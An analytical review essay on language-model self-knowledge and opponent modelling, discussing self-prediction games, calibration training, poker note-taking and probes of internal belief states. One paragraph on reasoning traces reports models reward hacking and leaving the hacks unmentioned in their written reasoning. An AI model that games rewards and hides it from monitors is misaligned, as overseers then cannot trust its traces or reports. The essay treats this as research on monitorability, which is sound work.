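Kim's self-awareness index was meant to measure what a model expects of itself by telling it that its opponents were "like you". Ackerman's other game compares the model with its own record. The model sees a question from the baseline test and is told that its earlier answer, which it isn't shown, was wrong. It then has to choose a different answer. To do this reliably, the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid that.

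The message about the earlier answer is sometimes false, so a model that was right the first time should switch to a wrong answer. The game therefore measures whether the model can predict itself rather than whether it can solve the problem.

Models often change their answers when the wording around a question changes, so not every change is evidence of self-knowledge. Ackerman measured how often this happens by sending a neutral message: "Your response was lost in transmission. Choose again." Suppose 20% of answers change after the neutral message and 60% after the message that the answer was wrong. The increase is 40 points out of a possible 80, which gives a score of 0.5. The best models scored about 0.5, and most scored much lower.

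A model could raise its score without predicting itself at all. It could choose at random, deliberately choose an implausible option, or make its choice noisier. Ackerman checked for each of these:

- A model choosing at random would do no better than chance on questions it had got wrong before. All the models with raised scores did better than that.
- A model choosing implausible options would have no special preference for its original second choice. Most models moved to their second choice more often than chance predicts, though some did not.
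- A noisier model would spread its probability more widely over the options than before. Several models did, including Grok 3 and Qwen 3.

GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed all the checks on both sets of multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's models were also among the most reluctant to delegate, so a model can look worse at judging its chances of answering correctly than at predicting what it will answer.

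Grok 3 had the opposite problem on short-answer questions. When it delegated a question, it sometimes volunteered the answer it would have given, and this often matched its baseline answer. But when told that its answer was wrong, it changed the answer no more often than after the neutral message. It could produce its baseline answer but did not use it to choose a different one.

The pattern of changes is odd for a player that knows what it would say. Such a player should fail to change its answer only when it can't tell which one it would have given, and even then a random choice among four options would differ from the original 75% of the time. All the models changed far less often than that. They were also *more* likely to change an answer they had been unsure of, as we would expect if the message made the leading answer slightly less likely, enough to change the result only when its lead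 was narrow.

A model told that an answer was wrong may also conclude that the question is a trick and avoid the obvious option. This strategy could pass all three checks while depending on what seems obvious to everyone. Experimenters could test for it by telling the model that *another* model's answer was wrong, using questions on which the two had disagreed. If the model abandons its own answer as often as when told that its own was wrong, the message wasn't making it think about what it had said.

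### Training a model to know what it knows

A model that is bad at judging its own knowledge may be able to learn to judge it better. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. They then trained small open models to make what they said they knew match what they could answer.

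Their method makes random changes to a model's internal settings to create many slightly different versions, tests each one, and moves the model towards the versions that did best. A version earns 2 points for a correct answer it had said it knew, 1 point for any answer it had said it didn't know, whether correct or wrong, and nothing for a wrong answer it had said it knew. Rewarding only agreement between what the model said it knew and what it got right would have encouraged it to answer everything wrong and say it knew nothing.

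Agreement is also a misleading way to measure the result. Gemini 3 Flash's claims matched its results on 90.7% of questions. But it answered 92.7% of questions correctly, so it would have done better by always claiming to know. Park and colleagues instead compare how often a model says yes when it is right (*H*) with how often it says yes when it is wrong (*F*). They convert both rates to positions on a normal curve and subtract:

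*d*′ = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*).

A model scores 0 if it says yes equally often in both cases, whatever that rate is. A score of about 1 is moderate. In the table, the percentages for *H* and *F* follow from the other figures Park and colleagues report. The last row shows the length rule from the invented example, counting a kept question as a yes.

| Player | Claims match results | Yes when right (*H*) | Yes when wrong (*F*) | *d*′ |
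|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.7% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.7% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.9% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 3B before training | 62.7% | 23% | 15% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B after training | 69.6% | 71% | 31% | 1.02 |
| Length rule (invented) | 66.0% | 63% | 30% | 0.87 |

After training, a model with three billion parameters could tell what it knew slightly better than the much larger commercial models could. Its accuracy also rose from 36% to 51%. But self-assessment can improve without better accuracy, since an even smaller Qwen model's self-assessment score rose from 0.20 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell by one percentage point.

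The length rule scores higher than Gemini 3 Flash. The measure corrects for a general tendency to say yes, but not for the use of surface cues. Training could easily teach a model that it tends to fail on certain kinds of question, just as the dolphin could have learned this from its reward history.

Like the animal researchers, Park and colleagues tested for transfer as a control. Training on English trivia also improved self-assessment on other question sets and in other languages. They also taught a model invented facts, then trained its self-assessment only on ordinary trivia. It still became better at judging whether it knew the invented facts. Knowing which topics it usually fails on would not help much with that. It is still unclear whether the invented facts it had learned well differed in some visible way from those it had learned badly.

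### Predicting success at longer tasks

Knowing whether it can answer a trivia question may not help a model much in deciding whether to take on a long task. Suppose a task has 50 independent steps, all of which must go right. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 61% of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish only about 22%. A model that misjudges its reliability by two percentage points per step could therefore badly misjudge its chance of finishing the task, unless it can notice and repair its mistakes.

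The evidence that models can predict their own success is mixed. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reviews work by Barkan and colleagues in which leading models predicted their success at tasks better than chance. Their predictions did not improve as the tasks became more familiar, and reasoning models predicted no better than others. Liu and colleagues also report that overconfidence led models to make poor decisions when working as agents.

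A model can predict its own successes better than chance and still be overconfident. Suppose it gives itself a 95% chance on the tasks it completes and 85% on those it fails. It ranks the tasks perfectly, but if it accepts any task it rates above 50%, it will accept them all. The ranking is enough for choosing between two tasks, but deciding whether to attempt a task at all also requires the right level of confidence.

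In research by Cash and colleagues that the review describes, people could adjust their confidence after seeing how they had done, but models had trouble doing so. Another study in the review found that reasoning at length can make a model's self-assessment worse while improving its answers. Writing several pages in support of an answer may make a model too confident in it.

Long tasks also have many surface cues to their difficulty, such as the length of the instructions or the number of files to change. Hampton's example of the friend with the six-year-old suggests a control. Experimenters could show a second model the same task descriptions, along with the first model's past results, and ask it to forecast the first model's success. If the second model's forecasts are just as accurate, the first model's own forecasts show only that it can recognise a hard task, which an observer can also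 do.

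## Written notes, reasoning traces and internal states as evidence

Researchers can get evidence from a language model that they can't get from a chimpanzee. Many models write about their opponents before they move, which chimpanzees can't do. Anyone who has downloaded an open model can also record and change the numbers inside it while it plays, whereas nobody can copy part of one chimpanzee's brain activity into another to see what the second one does. It may therefore seem that we no longer have to infer a player's thoughts from its moves.

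### Poker players that take notes

In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, play Texas Hold'em poker against one another. Each player has two private cards, and a player with weak cards can still win by betting so strongly that the others fold, or give up the hand. Lin and Hou varied whether the players had memory, a file of notes they could keep between hands, and whether their instructions included poker advice, such as which starting cards to play. They ran 20 sessions of up to 100 hands, five for each of the four combinations.

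The same model then scored the players' memory files on a scale of theory of mind:

- Level 0: nothing about any particular opponent.
- Level 1: a frequency, such as "folds 30%".
- Level 2: a trait, such as "aggressive player".
- Level 3: a conditional prediction, such as that an opponent who bets and then stops betting is probably weak.
- Level 4: a plan based on the opponent's habits, such as raising more often because he folds to aggression.
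- Level 5: what the opponent thinks about the player, such as "He knows I'm tight so my bluffs will get through". (A tight player bets on few hands.)

The highest level reached in a session averaged 3.0 for players with memory and advice, and 2.8 for players with memory alone. For players without memory, it was 0 in all ten sessions. Lin and Hou also describe individual players frequently reaching level 5, which is hard to reconcile with these averages.

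Lin and Hou use the notes and moves, as well as the scores, to argue that the notes reflect real opponent modelling. The notes became more sophisticated, moving from traits in the first seven hands to conditional predictions by about the fifteenth. The moves also seemed to fit the notes. One player wrote that "Doyle folds to aggression on the turn" (a late round of betting), then raised three times with a nine and a six until Doyle folded. Lin and Hou counted bluffs like this, made because the player expected that opponent to fold, in 18.2% of hands with memory and advice, 11.6% with memory alone, and none without memory.

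They also checked whether a player's play changed after it first wrote a label for an opponent. For 43 pairs of player and opponent, they combined how often the player raised, how much it bet and how often it folded to a raise, and compared the result before and after the label. The average shift was 0.51 on their scale, compared with 0.27 for players without memory, measured around arbitrary points in the session. If a player writes that Doyle folds too easily and then starts treating Doyle differently, the note seems to explain the change.

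### What the poker notes leave open

The contrast between 3 and 0 is much weaker evidence than it looks, because Lin and Hou forbade the players without memory to create or open any files and then scored the files. A player with no notes gets 0 however well it understands its opponents. The count of bluffs has the same problem, because it is hard to tell that a bluff relied on a prediction if the player had nowhere to record one. Ordinary bluffs were common in all four conditions. Lin and Hou acknowledge the unequal instructions and suggest adding players who reflect on their opponents but can't keep what they write. They also describe the modelling as unprompted, although they told players without poker advice to "track opponents".

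The scale measures how a player writes about its opponents, not whether what it writes is true, so a player that writes "he knows I'm tight" gets level 5 even if it is wrong. Lin and Hou checked 56 labels against the opponents' actual play, and 31 of them (55.4%) were in the right direction, compared with the 28 expected from guessing. GPT-4o gave exactly the same score as Claude on about 80% of a sample of notes, but this only means that the two language models classify the notes similarly.

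Most of the scale doesn't require mindreading either. A note that Doyle folds 30% of the time, or folds to aggression, describes what Doyle does, so a system that tracked only behaviour could reach level 4. Only level 5 requires a note to mention a belief, and poker players write such sentences all the time. Lin and Hou accept that Claude had probably trained on writing about poker strategy.

One result is more favourable to the notes. More emphatic labels tended to go to opponents whose play differed more from the table average (a correlation of 0.36, p = 0.005). But this measures only the size of the difference, not its direction, so the players may have noticed who was unusual without knowing in what way.

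There may not have been much to notice, because all the players were the same model. A copy that gets good cards in its first few hands will raise often and look aggressive, but the label "aggressive" will stop being true when its luck changes. All three players in a session also had the same memory and advice, so no note-taker played against a player without notes, and we can't tell whether the notes helped anyone to win. The gap between the richest and poorest player was wider with memory and advice than with advice alone, but not reliably (p = 0.15). Even a reliable difference wouldn't show that the notes helped, because one player's gain is another's loss. The average gap of 45,246 chips is also more than the 30,000 the three players started with in total, so either they could buy more chips or the figure is wrong.

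The larger shift in play after a note may have a statistical explanation. Suppose a player never adapts and raises in 25% of hands. If we split its 100 hands after the fifth, the raise rates before and after will differ by chance with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, because five hands are so few. If we split them after the fiftieth, the standard deviation is about 9 points. First labels often appeared within seven hands. If the comparison points for players without memory came later, the note-takers would seem to shift about twice as much even if their notes had no effect. Lin and Hou tested the shifts for significance and found nothing reliable (p = 0.26).

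Even a reliable shift wouldn't show that the note caused it. Losing a large pot to a bluff might lead a player both to write "aggressive" about the opponent and to start calling more of that opponent's bets.

### Editing the note

A better test is to change the note and keep everything else the same. Experimenters could save a game just before a decision and run it many times with the same cards and history. In half of the runs, they would change "Doyle folds to aggression" to "Doyle never folds". If the player bluffs Doyle less in those runs, the note affects its play. Rewording the note without changing its meaning should make no difference, and changing the note on the third player should matter much less for bluffs against Doyle. Lin and Hou didn't try this, though their set-up would suit it well.

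Editing a note about a habit tests only whether the player uses the habit. To test a belief, the experimenters could change "Doyle thinks I raise only with strong cards" to "Doyle thinks I bluff all the time". Under the original note, Doyle will fold when the player raises, so the player should bluff more, but bet less heavily with strong cards so that he doesn't fold. After the edit, the player should expect him to call, and so bluff less and bet heavily with strong cards. One edit should therefore change two kinds of decision in opposite directions. The written belief would then be what Whiten calls an intervening variable, a single state on which several responses depend.

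The player would still have shown only that it can use a belief it has read, as GPT-5.4 did in hide-and-seek when the researchers supplied the opponent's actual belief. To test whether the player can work out a belief itself, the experimenters could have it show its cards after a bluff, either while Doyle is at the table or while he is away. If the player tracks what Doyle thinks, its next note about him and its later bluffs should differ between the two cases.

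### Reasoning traces

A thinking model's reasoning trace is like a note written for a single move, and researchers can edit it in the same way. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) gives a minimum condition for learning anything from a trace. Let X be the prompt, Z the trace and O the output. The trace is informative only if

I(Z; O | X) > 0,

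which means that someone who already knows the prompt can predict the output better by reading the trace. Suppose a model bluffs in 30% of runs from a certain position, whatever its trace contains. The trace then tells us nothing about whether it will bluff.

A trace can meet the condition even if its stated reasons had no effect on the move. For example, a trace that ends "so I will raise" predicts the raise, even if the model would have raised without the preceding paragraph about what Doyle believes. Structured prompts that ask for a prediction first have the same weakness, since a model can write a prediction and then choose its move without using it.

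Recent work at OpenAI and Google gives further reason to doubt that written traces reliably reflect a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better pretraining improves reasoning without a written trace, while later training can increase a model's control over what it writes. Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from Google's safety report about a small training run that put pressure on the written reasoning. In that run, the share of reward hacks (ways to score well without doing the task properly) that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Whether a trace mentions the opponent's beliefs is therefore weak evidence of whether the model considered or used them.

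### Decoding a belief from inside the model

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple formula that tries to read something off from them. If *x* is the list of activations, a typical probe calculates

*p* = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*),

where σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Researchers choose the weights *w* and the constant *b* using examples with known answers, then try the probe on new ones.

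Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, did this early on with Mistral-7B, a small open model. In one of their stories, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk, with or without Noor seeing. The researchers gave the model the story and a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". Many parts of the network carried information about whether the statement was true. From a few parts, mostly in the middle layers, a probe could also predict with over 80% accuracy whether Noor would think it was true.

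Decoding a belief is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a probe can find information that the model isn't using, or isn't using to represent anyone's belief. Suppose an opponent in hide-and-seek estimates how often the player goes left. If the player has gone left in seven of ten rounds, the opponent's estimate might be 70%. A player that keeps a tally of its own moves, without representing the opponent at all, also contains the number 0.7. A probe trained to predict the opponent's belief would detect that number, and the result would look like evidence of mindreading.

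Researchers can check whether the model uses the information by changing its activations and seeing how the output changes, a method called steering. Zhu and colleagues pushed the activations in the direction their probe associated with false statements that the character believed. Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 33% to 66%, whereas a push in a random direction left it at 33%. Accuracy rose less, from 30% to 41%, on questions about what the character would do. Accuracy on true-belief questions fell from 95% to 85%, so part of the gain may have come from a general tendency to answer as if the character were mistaken.

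### Probes in strategic games

A model that answers questions about Noor's milk isn't playing against her. Sobotka and colleagues, whose comparison of estimates and best responses came up earlier, also used probes and steering in games. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in three settings:

- In repeated games with two options, the opponent chose between them with fixed probabilities. The probe had to recover those probabilities.
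- In a simplified poker game, three players each had one card from a deck of 20. The probe had to recover an opponent's card.
- In The Chameleon, all players but one know a secret word, and each gives a one-word clue. The probes had to recover the word and identify the player who didn't know it.

Sobotka and colleagues also asked the models the same questions in words. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers in four of five comparisons, with the secret word as the exception. The researchers conclude that the models' internal beliefs are better than the beliefs the models report.

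The comparison gives the probes an advantage, though. In the two-option games, a probe was trained on about 2,600 examples with the right answers, while the model had to answer without that practice. Some of the probe's accuracy may therefore come from its training, which could have taught it how a pattern in the activations relates to the opponent's strategy even if the model never infers that strategy.

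The internal estimates also became less reliable when they required several steps. When the larger models were told how often each of two types of opponent chose each option, a probe of their internal states could identify which type they were facing more than 75% of the time. When each type had one strategy for blue rounds and another for red ones, the probe's accuracy fell below 65%. The estimates also became less reliable as games went on. Early on, they changed with new evidence roughly as the rules of probability require, but by round 10 the correlation between their changes and the correct ones had fallen by more than half.

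To test whether the models acted on these estimates, Sobotka and colleagues steered them towards a different belief, such as that the opponent had a higher card. They then compared the steered model's choices with its choices when the opponent actually had one. In the two-option games, steering moved the model's choices closer to those it made in the real situation in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss in the poker game, the figure was close to chance.

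The 70% is evidence that something the probe found affects play. The weakness of the effect is harder to interpret. Sobotka and colleagues think the models make too little use of their internal beliefs, but the best direction for reading a belief may not be the one the model uses. The models were also biased towards whichever option came first in the prompt. They often gave the best response to the internal estimate a probability above 90% when it was listed first, but a much lower probability when it was listed second. A correct change in belief could fail to overcome that bias.

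Sobotka and colleagues also wrote the internal estimate into the prompt, which is the closest any of these studies came to editing a note. The written estimate affected the models' choices more than the internal one did and partly corrected their bias towards the first option, but it didn't consistently help them score more points.

These experiments probed for representations of strategies, cards, words and roles, none of which is an opponent's belief. In the two-option games, the opponent had no beliefs to represent. The results are evidence about opponent modelling, but a player could represent all of these things without attributing a thought to anyone.

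### Separating what Anna thinks from what is true

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, look for the step that Sobotka and colleagues' probes leave out. The models read texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", then completed a sentence about either Anna's belief or the cup. Each text contained two colours in random order, so a model couldn't succeed just by repeating the last one.

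Instead of pushing the activations in some direction, they copied a small part of them from one text into another. They found two parts with different jobs:

- One holds the colour. If the researchers copy it from a text in which the answer is red into one in which it is blue, the answer changes to red. It affects answers about reality almost as strongly as answers about Anna, so it doesn't mark the colour as something Anna believes.
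- The other, which they call a router, determines whose version of events the answer comes from. Copying it from a question about reality into a question about Anna makes the model give the cup's true colour. It doesn't bring along the colour from the other text.

The first part shows how probes can mislead. A researcher who decoded "blue" from it while the model was answering a question about Anna might report finding Anna's belief, but the same part would have held "red" if the question had been about the cup. The router is better evidence that a model distinguishes belief from fact. Steele and colleagues found it in models of about seven billion parameters from three families. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system for investigating how models work, also reports separate components for two kinds of belief state. Adjusting these components steered a model towards the kind a question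 called for, and spoiled fewer than 2% of previously correct answers.

Steele and colleagues didn't test whether the router affects predictions of what Anna will do. These predictions are what matter for a game, and steering had the smaller effect on them in Mistral.

### Whether the logical problem only moves inside

In the earlier notation, a mindreader predicts the opponent's move from an attributed belief, *b*, while its behaviour-reading twin makes the same prediction directly from the history, *h*. An experimenter who can edit the player's internal states can change *b* while leaving *h* as it is, and the mindreader's prediction should then change to match. The experimenter can't do this to a twin that has no intermediate state between *h* and the prediction.

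Access to a model's internal states is progress on the logical problem. Whiten could only infer an intervening variable from how a chimpanzee's responses varied together, whereas researchers can look for one inside an open model and alter it. They could find the variable using one cue and one response, such as a closed door and a forecast of the opponent's move. They could then alter it in a game where the opponent missed the news for a different reason and the player has to decide whether to bluff. If the player's bluffing changes as expected, separate rules for each cue and response become a poor explanation. The variable needn't resemble anything in a human brain, as Millière and Rathkopf's warning about unhuman mechanisms implies.

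A sceptic can still ask what the state is *about*, because Lurz's recipe works on internal states as well as on behaviour. In some of Steele and colleagues' texts, Carol sees Anna paint a cup blue but doesn't see Ben repaint it red, and the model completes "Carol thinks the cup is" with "blue". The sceptic can say the state represents "the last colour Carol saw" rather than "what Carol believes". The state has the same causes and effects under either description, so we can't find out which is right by changing it. The same difficulty applies to the hide-and-seek player's tally of 0.7, which would still be a tally even though changing it might well change the player's next move.

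More varied cues can help distinguish tracking beliefs from recording what was in view. For example, "the last colour Carol saw" doesn't describe a belief that the text states without mentioning seeing. Steele and colleagues compared stated beliefs with beliefs inferred from what someone saw, heard or missed. In models without instruction training, the part that controlled one kind had 74% to 97% of its usual effect on the other. But this part holds the colour, and it is used for facts as well. They studied the router using stated beliefs. If a router identified that way also worked for inferred beliefs, it would be much harder to describe as just a record of what was in view.

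A sceptic might then suggest that the model keeps track of versions of events rather than minds. Steele and colleagues report in a companion paper that models use the same arrangement for fiction, counterfactuals and other times. It may be closer to understanding an outdated photograph, which three-year-olds find about as hard as understanding false belief, than to anything specific to people. This could still be mindreading, since attributing a belief to Anna may consist of keeping her version of events separate and using it to work out what she will do. But we also need evidence that the model uses her version in this way.

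Steele and colleagues mention four conditions that philosophers have proposed for treating an internal state as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. These conditions concern a model's own beliefs, including its beliefs about an opponent. In Sobotka and colleagues' games, the internal estimates were fairly accurate, but they lost coherence as play went on and had only a modest influence on moves. Nobody has yet shown that a model's estimate of what its opponent believes meets all four conditions in a game.

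If an experiment found and altered a state in a language model that represented an opponent's belief, a sceptic could still say that the model doesn't represent it *as* a belief. But a neuroscientist who did the same with a person's brain would face the same objection, because someone could still explain that state by its observable causes, and we don't usually conclude that people can't attribute beliefs. If no possible experiment on a person could answer the objection, it isn't a special reason to doubt that a language model can attribute them.
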